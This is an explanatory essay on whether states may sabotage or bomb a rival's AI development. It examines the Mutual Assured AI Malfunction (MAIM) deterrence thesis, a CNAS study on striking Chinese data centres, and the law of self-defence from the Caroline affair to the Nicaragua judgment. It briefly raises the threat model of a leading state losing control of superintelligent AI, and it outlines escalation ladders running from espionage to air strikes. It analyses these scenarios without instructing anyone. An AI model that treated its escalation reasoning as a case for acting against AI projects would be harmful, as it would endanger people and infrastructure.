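# Unilateral pre-emptive action against other actors' AI development: authority, notice and oversight

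## What does acting first against another's AI project mean, and who proposes it?

Unilateral action against another actor's AI development means disrupting, damaging or destroying an AI project abroad to stop it before it succeeds. The attacker decides alone, without a mandate from an international body. Strategists usually picture two great powers, one of which comes to believe that the other is close to superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. No such system exists yet. The worried government fears that its rival will use the system to gain lasting dominance, or will lose control of it and everyone will suffer. It must decide whether to wait or act first. "Acting first" here covers both pre-emption, which answers an attack about to happen, and prevention, which answers a danger that may arise later.

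The decision looks urgent only to people who already hold certain beliefs about AI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, US policy circles came to believe after the release of ChatGPT that human-level AI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would seize lasting dominance. The last of these beliefs has since reached the top of the US government. Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, quotes Donald Trump telling reporters in July 2026 that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period". Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds such talk worrying because the extreme risks of AI threaten both the US and China.

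### Means and actors

The means range from spying to bombing. Spying on a rival's plans or copying its models does not stop a project, but it is included here because anyone who wants to stop a project has to find it first. Sabotage is deliberate physical or cyber disruption or damage that the saboteur usually does not acknowledge. A cyberattack can also be more or less open, and too large for the victim to mistake for an accident. Air strikes, which the literature classes as "kinetic attack", destroy buildings and may kill the people in them.

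Most of the writing assumes that one state acts against another, but the target would often be a company. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* points out that American and Chinese companies lead the world by a wide margin in developing frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. An attack by either country on the other's project would therefore probably hit a company's data centre. A company could also act without any public authority, breaking into a competitor's systems because it was convinced that the competitor was about to build something uncontrollable.

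Acting first means damaging something inside a rival's project. Export controls, such as the existing US restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, serve some of the same ends by withholding goods that a government's own firms, or firms under its influence, would otherwise sell. They leave the rival's territory, machines and staff untouched, and the rival remains free to buy elsewhere or build its own.

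### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known argument on the subject comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that great powers will come to use threats of sabotage to deter each other from pursuing superintelligence. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

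Their reasoning begins with automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their own successors with little or no human work. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay that introduced the paper to general readers, explains that such research could give the first nation to have it an expanding lead in both offence and defence. The leading state might then lose control of its AI, which would endanger every other state, or keep control and directly threaten its rivals' survival. A rival government stands to lose everything in either case, so it need not work out which will happen. According to *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post that summarises the paper, states in that position "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects".

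The argument continues that training a frontier model ties up large, fixed installations for a long time, and that an adversary has many ways to spoil the work, from quietly degrading a training run to physically disabling the equipment. If every government knows this, none can expect to pursue superintelligence undisturbed, and a prudent one will not try. The TIME essay says that if Beijing were about to build AI that improves itself before any American laboratory did, the United States might reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. It says Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin can be expected to do the same if an American laboratory gets there first. An American reader who accepts the thesis therefore has to accept that American data centres are targets too.

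Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out an escalation ladder, a series of steps by which a state could raise the pressure. It starts with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage and then to cyberattacks that the attacker makes little effort to hide. If these fail, "some leaders may contemplate kinetic attacks on datacenters", according to a passage that a reader quoted in response to *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, though Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think such attacks would probably be unnecessary. The last step is broader hostilities, in which the conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI. They want governments to tell each other their ladders in advance. They also recommend building AI infrastructure far from population centres and giving rivals some view into data centres, so that a state with nothing to hide can show it.

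MAIM is compared to nuclear deterrence, but under MAIM a state threatens to attack a project that has not yet harmed anyone, whereas mutual assured destruction threatens a response to a nuclear attack. The TIME essay calls the MAIM attack "retaliation", although the rival would only have trained a model. It also describes sabotage as "preemptive" where the post uses "preventively", and the two words have very different legal implications.

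The paper describes MAIM as a deterrence dynamic and predicts that it will become the default. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* likewise restates the argument as a forecast of what great powers will do, before examining its premises. Other critics doubt that such threats would deter anyone. The TIME essay contains no call to attack any existing project, but it does urge the United States to make clear that any destabilising rival project will provoke retaliation, and to expand its capacity for cyberattack and its surveillance of foreign AI programmes. It recommends the threat in the hope that no attack will happen. The reader who quoted the passage on kinetic attacks praised the paper's candour but complained that it kept calling an outcome inevitable while also wanting it to happen, as if to produce a self-fulfilling prophecy. The complaint has some force, because a threat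 deters only if the state that makes it is ready to carry it out. A government that followed the essay's advice would therefore need plans, tools and somebody entitled to give the order.

Deterrence is one of three parts of their strategy. Another part, nonproliferation, includes export controls on chips and a proposal for high-end chips with built-in limits on what they may do. That proposal is closer to sabotage than an ordinary export control is. A limit the buyer knows about is a condition of sale, but if the seller's government later used a hidden switch to cripple a working data centre, that would be hard to tell from sabotage.

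### The CNAS study and its reception

American policy circles already recognised acting first as an option before 2026. CNAS (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, placed military pre-emption at one end of the US debate and an AI version of the Manhattan Project at the other. It urged humility because nobody knows whether human-level AI is possible. The following August, the same think tank published a study that brought the option to a much wider public.

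CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by former White House official Jacob Stokes, deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. Stokes assumes, without predicting it, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and follows the choices of Washington and Beijing through four phases: both states are pursuing it, one is about to get it, one has it alone, and both have it. In his account, a state that builds AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and could fail to do so, so he does not accept the premise that makes acting first look necessary.

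The study closes with nine recommendations. One, which bears directly on acting first, is that the United States should conduct a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China has it first. A third is to open diplomatic channels with allies and with China to discuss AGI. Think tanks routinely run exercises of this general kind. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* on a series run by the RAND Corporation, in which participants face an invented AI crisis while someone plays the National Security Advisor.

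A state that has fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, Stokes writes in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. He thinks that sabotage by cyberattack might not bring large-scale retaliation because, according to Dir.bg's Bulgarian news report *Съветник на Обама* ("Adviser to Obama"), states have come to treat cyberattacks, up to a point, as normal practice below the level of war. He calls missiles and bombs the "final option", the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate. Bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, he also wants Washington to begin assessing what intelligence it would need to justify increasingly aggressive measures, and he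 told an online event that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should examine such scenarios.

Some headlines were blunter than the study. TechRadar's attributed the instruction to bomb Chinese data centres to a former Obama official. The headline of *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) stayed closer to the study, but the article described Stokes's idea as "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens". *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) presented the discussion as a proposal. It is an AI-generated entry in an OECD incident monitor and carries a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views. The Chinese portal China.com also presented the discussion as a proposal in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), roughly "'Utterly reckless': US think tank actually proposes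 'military strikes' on Chinese data centres", though the accompanying summary more carefully describes CNAS as publicly discussing such strikes.

Discussing a strike, rehearsing the decision and recommending the strike are different, but most of the headlines didn't distinguish between them. Still, the difference is smaller than the study's defenders might like. An exercise on when and how to intervene makes sense only if intervention is a real possibility, and agencies that have settled what evidence would justify a strike have partly prepared for one.

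The sharpest Chinese reply came in a September 2026 editorial in Global Times, a newspaper under the Communist Party's *People's Daily*. The editorial calls the study highly inflammatory and describes talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure as "indistinguishable from terrorism". It stresses CNAS's close ties to the US government. Kurt Campbell, who later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, was among its founders, and the editorial warns that ideas from such institutions can become official policy when their authors return to office. It also argues that once a country may label another's supercomputers, chip plants, power grids or communications hubs a strategic threat, no such installation is safe anywhere and the global digital order collapses. This objection does not depend on anyone's motives, and it applies equally to MAIM, under which every leading AI power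 is a possible target. The editorial is weaker on the study's content, since it leaves out the scenario exercise and the recommendation to talk to China.

An editorial in a party newspaper shows what the party is willing to see published, but it does not commit the Chinese government. By contrast, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University argues that no country can manage the gravest AI risks alone, and wants AI safety on the agenda of high-level meetings between China and the United States. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, the American strategists Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make itself resilient enough to withstand whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the race or restrict it.

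No government has publicly acknowledged attacking a foreign AI project to stop it. The nearest event is Iran's missile strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, which knocked out some American military systems, according to TechRadar. Iran struck during a war, and no public evidence suggests that it meant to halt the training of a model. The lack of an acknowledged case is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because saboteurs rarely reveal what they have done and a laboratory may never learn why its training run failed.

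### The ban on force, and three questions for any decision

The Charter of the United Nations, a treaty that nearly every state has joined, sets the basic rule. Article 2(4) forbids states to use force against each other, which mainly means military violence and acts with comparable effects. It also forbids threats of force, which poses a difficulty for a doctrine that consists of threats. The Charter has two exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force to keep or restore international peace, but the United States, China and Russia each hold a veto, so each can block authorisation of force against its own AI projects. The second exception is self-defence, which Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". Training an AI model does not look like an armed attack, though there is at least one argument that a bid for superintelligence is an act of war. Spying and sabotage may fall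 below the level of force, in which case other rules govern them.

Suppose a head of government wants to disable a foreign data centre by cyberattack tonight. Authority is the power to give that order. International law must not prohibit the attack, and the state's own constitution and statutes must give that power to the head of government rather than to a cabinet or parliament. Notice is the duty to tell others, before or after the attack, whether they are a few legislators in confidence, the Security Council, allies or the target itself. Oversight is the power of others to examine the decision, stop it, or punish those who made it wrongly.

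A decision can meet the requirements for authority, notice or oversight without meeting the others. For example, a leader with full authority under domestic law may tell nobody, and a legislature that receives prompt notice may have no means of stopping the operation. Secrecy makes the mismatch worse, because covert sabotage works best when few people know of it, and every person with a right to notice adds to the risk of a leak. Under MAIM, the threat has to be public to deter, but the attack that carries it out may have to stay hidden. The TIME essay addresses its advice to "the U.S." rather than to a particular office in its government. CNAS recommends an exercise to test when and how to intervene, but does not mention in any of its nine recommendations who would approve the intervention, who would be told of it, or who could call it off.

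## What separates pre-emption from prevention?

A government that bombs a foreign data centre will almost certainly call it self-defence, because that is the only exception to the UN Charter's ban on force that needs nobody else's permission. The strength of the claim depends largely on whether an attack was imminent, meaning so near that waiting would forfeit the chance to stop it, though nobody has settled how near that is. Many governments and lawyers accept that self-defence covers pre-emption, which is force used against an imminent attack, but most of them do not extend it to prevention, when no attack is imminent yet.

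### The Caroline and Webster's formula

In December 1837 rebels against British rule in Canada held Navy Island, in the Niagara River, and American sympathisers brought them men and arms. On the night of the 29th, Canadian militia under British authority crossed to the American shore, set fire to the steamer Caroline, which had carried some of these supplies, and cast it adrift above Niagara Falls. Probably one American died. *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense* (Waxman, 2018) describes how close the raid came to causing a war. New York State tried a British subject for murder, and in autumn 1841 the American general Winfield Scott put the risk of war at 50 per cent, though that figure may be too high.

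US Secretary of State Daniel Webster told the British minister in Washington, in a letter that Oakley (2020) dates to 24 April 1841, that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The British envoy Lord Ashburton later accepted this as the law but disagreed with Webster about the facts.

"Necessity of self-defence" rules out striking for advantage, for revenge or to preserve a balance of power. The state that struck bears the burden of proof. "Instant" means that the need to act exists now. The word describes the necessity, not the attack, and much of the later dispute depends on that distinction. "Overwhelming" means that prudence alone does not justify a strike. "No choice of means" requires that nothing milder would have worked. Webster wanted Britain to show that warning the people on board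 would have been useless, that the raiders could not have waited for daylight, and that seizing the ship would not have been enough.

"No moment for deliberation" is the hardest phrase to take literally, and a more workable reading is that no time remains to try anything else. The literal reading would rule out any strike that a government had studied for months, discussed with its lawyers and rehearsed. It would permit only a reflexive response, with no room for any authorisation procedure. Webster also required that the force not be unreasonable or excessive, and that it stay within the necessity that justified it. A state that could lawfully stop one dangerous training run could not go on to wreck its rival's whole computing industry.

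The raid was a poor example of acting first. The insurgents had occupied Canadian soil and shelled the mainland weeks before, so the raiders were trying to weaken an attack already under way. Waxman admits that he used to describe the case wrongly. Forcese, in *Impasse*, a chapter of his book on the affair, cites the affidavit of an American whom the raiders captured. The man had heard the watch tell the crew to sleep well because they would be ferrying more men the next day. So even the forward-looking part of the British case concerned reinforcements expected the next day for insurgents who were already shooting.

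Later lawyers nevertheless made Webster's words the standard test for acting first, and the Nuremberg Tribunal used them when it judged Germany's invasion of Norway. Anyone who cites the Caroline to justify attacking a country that has not fired a shot is relying on Webster's words, because the facts of the case offer little support. Waxman thinks those words allow a more flexible standard than a bright-line rule.

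### Looser readings of imminence

On the traditional reading, an attack is imminent when the enemy is visibly about to launch it, with its troops massing or its aircraft ready. Governments have found this test harder to apply since weapons became faster and easier to hide.

One alternative lets a state act in its last window of opportunity, the final point at which it can still defend itself effectively. In a narrow version that the Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein called interceptive self-defence, the state may act before the enemy fires, but only once the enemy has committed itself to an armed attack in an apparently irrevocable way.

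Thomas Oakley, a retired US military lawyer, defends a much wider version in the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026). He argues that Webster's test is about necessity and that imminence is only one consideration within it. He sets three conditions. The adversary must threaten or commit an armed attack or something equivalent. Alternatives to force must have failed or be impracticable. Competent intelligence must indicate that an armed response is required now to protect national security. He thinks the third condition can be met when a state is about to reach "strategic immunity", the point at which the consequences of attacking it would be too severe. He calls this preventive self-defence and says it has real legal weight.

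Oakley's intelligence condition refers to national security interests, which are much broader than safety from attack. His first condition should supply the limit, but he loosens it too by writing that building an existentially dangerous arsenal, with the intent and capability to use it, "begins to satisfy" that condition. He still requires a state that uses force on this ground to give the world a thorough public explanation, including the intelligence it relied on, which covert sabotage could hardly satisfy.

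In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed judging imminence by the nature and immediacy of the threat, the probability of an attack, whether it belongs to a continuing pattern of armed activity, its likely scale, and whether there is likely to be a later and less harmful chance to stop it. Under his proposal, a state need not know exactly where the attack will come. His factors were meant for attacks by armed groups such as terrorist organisations, which may already have struck several times, but others have since applied them to a state's weapons programme. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE argues that Iran posed an imminent threat to Israel because Israel was entitled to assume that Iran would use a nuclear warhead as soon as it had one.

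The British government took up Bethlehem's approach in 2017, in Wright's *Attorney General’s speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies*. When announcing the speech, it argued that international law must adapt because people can now quickly direct attacks that once took months to plan. Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s “Modern Law of Self-Defence”—Part I* replied sharply that the Attorney General had run together two very different ideas of imminence. Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s “Modern Law of Self-Defence”—Part II*, which finds the American position open to similar doubts, identifies these ideas as the imminence of an armed attack and the immediate necessity of defensive action. The two usually coincide when tanks are massing at a border, but they can come years apart when the danger is a technology.

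The United States had gone further in 2002. In a June speech reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bush and Preventive War*, George W. Bush told graduating officers at West Point that "if we wait for threats to fully materialize, we will have waited too long". In the chapter on weapons of mass destruction in that September's National Security Strategy, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, his administration acknowledged that lawyers had often accepted pre-emption only against an imminent threat, usually a visible mobilisation. It wanted to adapt the concept of an imminent threat to enemies who could hide their weapons and use them without warning. It argued that the greater the threat, the stronger the case for acting, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack".

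The administration called this pre-emption. *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* (O'Hanlon and Rice, 2002) pointed out that it had widened the word to cover preventive war. But the Strategy was narrower in one respect than its reputation suggests, because it dealt with "rogue states" and terrorists, whom the administration thought the threat of retaliation would not restrain. It contrasted them with the cautious Soviet leaders whom the United States had deterred. A strategist who wants to apply its reasoning to China has to explain why China belongs with the rogue states.

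The main institutional reply came from a panel that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan announced in September 2003, a few months after the American invasion of Iraq. In a note published with the panel's report, Annan recalled that member states had been deeply divided over the nature of the threats they faced and the use of force against them. According to UN News' *High-level panel named by Annan proposes far-reaching changes to bolster UN*, the panel affirmed that a state may defend itself pre-emptively when an attack is truly imminent, and added that the Security Council might have to act earlier than before against terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. The panel's 2004 report leaves non-imminent threats to the Council. When a danger is not imminent, a government has time to put its evidence to the Council and, if the Council refuses, to try negotiation, deterrence and containment.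 The panel also warned that if one state may act preventively on its own judgement, every state may.

I find nothing in this reply that answers the "last chance" reading on its own terms. The panel assumed that a threat that is not imminent leaves time to act, but Oakley argues that this time can run out before the threat becomes imminent.

The disagreement is therefore about whether a closing chance to act can justify acting first when no attack is approaching. Moral philosophers have argued over the same point.

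### The moral arguments

Lubin, in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, calls Michael Walzer arguably the most influential contemporary theorist of just war. Walzer thought Webster's formula too strict, and in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he proposed that a state may strike first against a "sufficient threat". This requires three things: the enemy shows a clear intent to injure, it is preparing actively enough to make that intent a real danger, and waiting would greatly increase the risk. A shrinking opportunity to act is relevant only to the third condition. A rival's growing power does not satisfy the test, because power alone is not evidence of intent.

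David Luban argues in *Preventive War* (2004) that if every state were permitted to wage preventive war, wars would become more common and many would begin from mistakes. Rivals often fear each other's growth. If that fear justified war, each would be entitled to attack the other, and knowing this would give each a further reason to attack early. Luban makes an exception for rogue states, which he defines as militaristic states with an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on it and a growing capacity to do serious harm. He thinks their character and record make an attack probable enough to justify a threatened state in acting before the attack is imminent. The exception is hard to keep small, because the government that fears a rival also decides whether that rival is a rogue.

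A further objection is that preventive strikes can kill people for what others might later choose to do, which treats them as guilty in advance. Someone who kills in self-defence normally kills an attacker, or at least a party to an attack. But the engineers, guards and cleaners in a data centre may have harmed nobody, and their government may not have decided to harm anybody. One answer is that a person can do wrong before any attack by recklessly endangering others, as a laboratory might by running an experiment it could not control. That is a serious answer where the danger is loss of control, but it does little to justify a strike against a safe project that might make a rival dominant. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane would accept some preventive force, but only under institutions that hold its users to account.

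### One project, five stages

Suppose a state watches a rival buy a large number of advanced chips, train a powerful model on them, start automated AI research, build the results into weapons, and finally order an attack. The table shows the earliest of these five stages at which each reading could allow the watching state to use force unilaterally. The placements are judgements, because the lawyers and philosophers behind these readings were not writing about this case.

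| Reading | What it mainly measures | Earliest stage for acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Webster's formula, on the traditional reading | Nearness of the attack and lack of alternatives | Order to attack |
| Dinstein's interceptive self-defence | The rival's commitment to attack | Order to attack |
| Last chance, as in the Lieber Institute essay | Closing of the chance to act | Automated AI research, if the rival is already hostile |
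| Bethlehem's factors | Both nearness and the closing chance, without fixed weights | Weapons, if the rival seems likely to use them |
| White House strategy of 2002 | Size of the danger | Training, if the rival is a rogue state |
| High-level Panel | Nearness of the attack | Order to attack; the Security Council could act earlier |
| Walzer's sufficient threat | Intent, preparation and the risk of waiting | Weapons, if hostile intent is clear |
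| Luban's rule | Probability of attack | Order to attack; weapons, if the rival is a rogue state |

An observer can learn very little from a rival's chip purchases, because the same chips can serve a bank or a weather service. Training a model reveals more about what the rival can do, but hardly anything about whom it means to harm. Lubin finds that the UN Charter and the other main bodies of law impose only limited rules on peacetime preparation for war, from arms development to military training. He regards this as a defect, but it means that a state does not give its neighbours a right to attack it merely by preparing for war.

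At the weapons stage the rival has something it could use, but great powers build many weapons mainly to deter, so evidence of intent still matters. Once the rival orders an attack, every reading in the table permits a response, but waiting for the order may leave too little time to stop the attack, since a cyberattack can follow its order within seconds. The British argument about faster attacks therefore supports acting late in the weapons stage, when there is good evidence that the rival has decided to strike, but not acting against the earlier research.

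### "Pre-emptive" in writing on AI

The readings divide most sharply over automated AI research, where advocates of MAIM place their main red line. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that states would threaten to "preemptively sabotage" rival projects they saw as imminent threats to their survival. They expect powerful states to regard a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as such a threat, and think automated AI research on a huge scale would clearly warrant disruption.

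In legal terms, the sabotage is prevention. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say it would not be a response to an attack. In their essay "imminent" describes the arrival of a capability, whereas in the Caroline tradition it describes an attack. They compare MAIM to American "preemption" of Iran's nuclear programme, which raises the same difficulty as Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor in Iraq. They reserve "preventive war" for a war that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might start if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. They seem to use the two terms to separate sabotage from war, which is a difference of scale, whereas lawyers use them to mark a difference of timing.

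O'Hanlon and Rice defined pre-emption as a response to an imminent attack, but some lawyers use the term differently. Grimal and Pollard, in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, use "pre-emptive" for self-defence against threats that are not imminent, and hope to re-categorise some of it as "anticipatory", their preferred word for the lawful kind. A minister who hears that a strike would be pre-emptive should therefore ask which attack it would stop, and what evidence shows that the rival has decided to launch it.

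### Does fast progress erase the distinction?

The best argument for acting at the research stage is that there may be no later chance. If automated research gave a rival the expanding lead that proponents of MAIM fear, sabotage and bombing might soon stop working against it. The last chance to stop the rival would come before it had planned any attack, so a rule that made potential victims wait for one would not protect them in practice. Oakley's term "strategic immunity" describes the same predicament.

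The chance to prevent an attack can close before the attack is near, but its closing does not bring the attack any nearer. Suppose a government thinks a rival has an even chance of building superintelligence, and a one in ten chance of attacking if it does. The chance of an attack by that route is one in twenty. If the government learns that sabotage will become impossible next month, the chance of attack is still one in twenty, but waiting longer than that would forfeit the chance to sabotage. If the attack would mean annihilation, the government may decide that one in twenty is too high a risk and strike. It would then be reasoning from the size of the danger, as the Bush administration did in 2002, and it should defend the strike on that ground.

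A country can lose its chance to stop a rival from getting a weapon without later being attacked with it. The United States lost its chance to keep the Soviet Union from getting a nuclear bomb when the Soviets tested one in August 1949, and no Soviet nuclear attack on the United States followed. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that nuclear deterrence kept the peace afterwards, and that superintelligence might undo that deterrence. This is a real difference between the cases, but it makes the argument depend on a forecast of how a technology that does not exist would affect the balance of power.

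Their argument also depends on rivals having time to respond before automated research produces superintelligence. David Abecassis objected that the research might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the interval at months to years, which leaves plenty of time for disruption. But that would also leave time for warnings, offers of inspection and an appeal to the Security Council, so the attacker could not easily claim that it had "no choice of means". If Abecassis is right, the urgency is real, but the attacker would have to act before it could properly check what its rival was doing.

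Grimal and Pollard try to use prediction to bridge the gap between pre-emption and prevention. They imagine an AI system that in 2021 foresees a threat for 2029, and would let it judge necessity by the conditions it forecasts for that year. They accept that the law does not generally allow this now. A forecast eight years ahead would have to account for everything that diplomacy, a change of government or a change of mind might do in the meantime, and there is more to account for over a longer interval.

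A rival that learned of a policy of attacking at the research stage would also face a planned attack with chosen targets and a known trigger. Lubin notes that the US Defense Department's concepts for cyberspace already include placing malware in an adversary's networks ahead of time. A state that found such malware in its data centres shortly before it meant to start automated research might have a better claim to pre-emption than the state that put it there. This is the spiral of mutual fear that Luban describes, but both states would have less time to think.

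A preventive strike can therefore be urgent without being pre-emptive. If a rival has committed itself to attack, as in Dinstein's version, a closing chance to stop it is a good reason to act, but the closing chance doesn't mean the rival has made that commitment. The difference affects who gets a say in the decision. A leader who learns that missiles are about to launch may have minutes, and can hardly wait for a legislature. A leader who plans for years to strike when a rival crosses a stated red line may also have to act quickly on the day, but will have had years to seek authority for the plan.

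## Does international law allow force against a rival's AI project?

Present international law gives little support for a strike against a rival's AI project. Article 51 of the UN Charter makes self-defence depend on an armed attack, and developing AI is not one, even if the aim is superintelligence. Self-defence could apply if the rival used its AI to attack, and many governments would also accept force if such an attack were about to happen.

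In a 2024 post in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* series, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen identify three situations in which a state may lawfully use force on another's territory: the other state consents, the Security Council authorises it, or the state is defending itself against an actual or imminent armed attack. A government racing for superintelligence will not consent to the destruction of its own project, and the great powers can veto Security Council authorisation, so that leaves self-defence.

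The ban on force protects a state's territory, whoever owns the buildings on it, so an attacker could not avoid the ban by arguing that it had only struck a company. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was damaged, perhaps by a drone that landed nearby. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Iran's bombardment of those two countries began an international armed conflict with each of them, although Amazon is American. A state that bombed its rival's computers in a third country would therefore have to justify using force against that country as well.

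### What counts as an armed attack

The Charter does not define an armed attack, so lawyers usually start from *Nicaragua v. United States*, a 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. The United States had trained and armed the contras, who were fighting the Nicaraguan government, and was responsible for mining Nicaraguan ports. It claimed to be defending El Salvador, where Nicaragua had allegedly armed rebels, but the Court rejected that justification.

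The judges distinguished the gravest uses of force, which are armed attacks, from lesser ones, which are unlawful but do not trigger a right of self-defence. The distinction depends on the operation's "scale and effects". Regular troops crossing a border can commit an armed attack, and so can armed bands that a state sends, if their raid is equally grave. A mere frontier incident is not an armed attack. Neither is giving rebels weapons or logistical support, although the Court said that such support might still be a threat or use of force, or unlawful intervention.

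The armed-attack test can cover attacks by new means. The International Court of Justice held in its advisory opinion *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) that the UN Charter's rules on force apply "regardless of the weapons employed". If a state used AI to run a cyberattack that wrecked another country's power grid and killed many people, the victim would have a strong claim to self-defence. Giving a powerful model to foreign insurgents looks more like supplying them with weapons, which the Court has held is not an armed attack. Training a model at home does no violence abroad, so it is further from an armed attack than supplying weapons.

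The Nicaragua judgment also bears directly on arms races. The United States had complained that Nicaragua was arming itself excessively and that this proved its aggressive intent. The International Court of Justice considered it irrelevant whether this was true, because international law limits a state's armaments only through rules that the state has accepted, and this holds for all states without exception. Nicaragua's build-up was tiny compared with what strategists fear from superintelligence, and the judges were not considering a weapon that might make all others useless. But an exception for AI would need a legal basis, and no treaty that both China and the United States have joined forbids either of them to build superintelligence.

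The judgment leaves two points open to argument. Neither side had raised the question of an imminent attack, so the Court expressed no view on it, and states can still argue for competing readings of imminence. The United States has also long rejected the distinction between an armed attack and a lesser use of force, and maintains that any unlawful force can trigger self-defence. That view would lower the threshold, but a government would still have to show that its rival had used force or was about to.

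The closest legal study of the problem is Corn and Jensen's chapter *"Attacking" Big Data* (2023), which considers both thresholds. Corn and Jensen begin with the threat that China's AI development poses to American security, then ask whether the United States could lawfully interfere with the huge data sets that give China an advantage. In the Lieber Institute post that summarises the chapter, they conclude that China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack or a use of force against the United States, which rules out a response in self-defence.

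Corn and Jensen think that some cyber sabotage of Chinese AI could be lawful because it would fall below the level of force, which makes their rejection of the self-defence argument more persuasive. They wrote before the MAIM paper appeared, however, and dealt with competition for technological leadership, not with a sudden leap to superintelligence. An advocate of MAIM could fairly say that they never considered the most dangerous case. But the danger of a technology does not make research into it an attack. Their phrase "extremely unlikely" perhaps leaves room for a self-defence claim against a project so closely tied to a planned attack that the two cannot be separated, but that claim would rest mainly on the plan.

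### Necessity and proportionality

Even if a court accepted that an armed attack had begun or was imminent, the defender could take only measures that were, in the words of the Nicaragua judgment, "proportional to the armed attack and necessary to respond to it". The International Court of Justice confirmed in its 1996 opinion that both conditions apply whatever means of force a state uses.

Necessity would be hard to show for an air strike, partly because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who advocate MAIM, expect that lesser forms of disruption would usually be enough and that bombing would probably be unnecessary. If they are right, a government that bombed a data centre before trying those lesser means would fail the necessity test. If they are wrong and the rival can quickly repair or move its project, one raid may only delay it. The attacker would then need a campaign of strikes and would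 have to show that each one was necessary.

Proportionality is harder to apply to an AI project because there is no attack to measure the response against. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can be a proportionate response to a rival's bid for "complete power", which might defeat the nuclear deterrence that now prevents mass slaughter. They compare the force used with a feared outcome. If that outcome is the end of a country, nearly any amount of force seems proportionate, and the requirement no longer restrains anyone. The older test compares the force with an actual or approaching attack, which at least gives a court something to examine.

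The risk of escalation also affects whether force is proportionate. In their pleadings before the 1996 opinion, some states argued that a nuclear response could never be proportionate, because a nuclear exchange would probably escalate. The judges declined to calculate that risk, but they said that states considering a nuclear response must keep it in mind. They did not extend the point to conventional strikes. It seems reasonable to extend it to a conventional air strike by one nuclear power on the territory of another, because the attacker cannot control which weapons are used in reply.

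### The "act of war" argument

Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues criticised threats to sabotage superintelligence projects as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this confuses self-defence with aggression. They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, while a rival that threatens its project is trying to preserve some balance of power. In their view, a bid for dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war".

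This may well be right as a prediction of how frightened governments will talk, but it has a gap as a legal claim because "act of war" is not one of the UN Charter's categories. The phrase comes from an older system in which states could largely decide for themselves when they had reason to go to war. The Charter replaced that system with a general ban on force and an exception for self-defence against armed attacks, so calling a research programme an act of war does not bring it within the exception. Hendrycks and Khoja cite no treaty, judgment or government's legal opinion for their claim.

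The balance of power does not provide a legal basis for force either. In the Nicaragua case, the United States had objected to Nicaragua's foreign policy and alliances as well as its weapons. The International Court of Justice replied that, whatever effect alliances have on military balances, no rule of customary law prevents a state from coordinating its foreign policy with another. A state can lawfully become more powerful, even to an alarming degree, if it breaks no other rules in doing so.

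The essay's wording suggests Hendrycks and Khoja know that the law does not yet support their position. They concede that building superintelligence is "not yet widely viewed as a grave escalation". They then argue that norms adapt to strategic realities and should become more accepting of sabotage in the name of self-preservation. "At that point", they write, states will find it easy to justify their actions. The heading about an act of war is in the present tense, but the argument under it concerns future norms, so it gives a government no legal basis for acting today.

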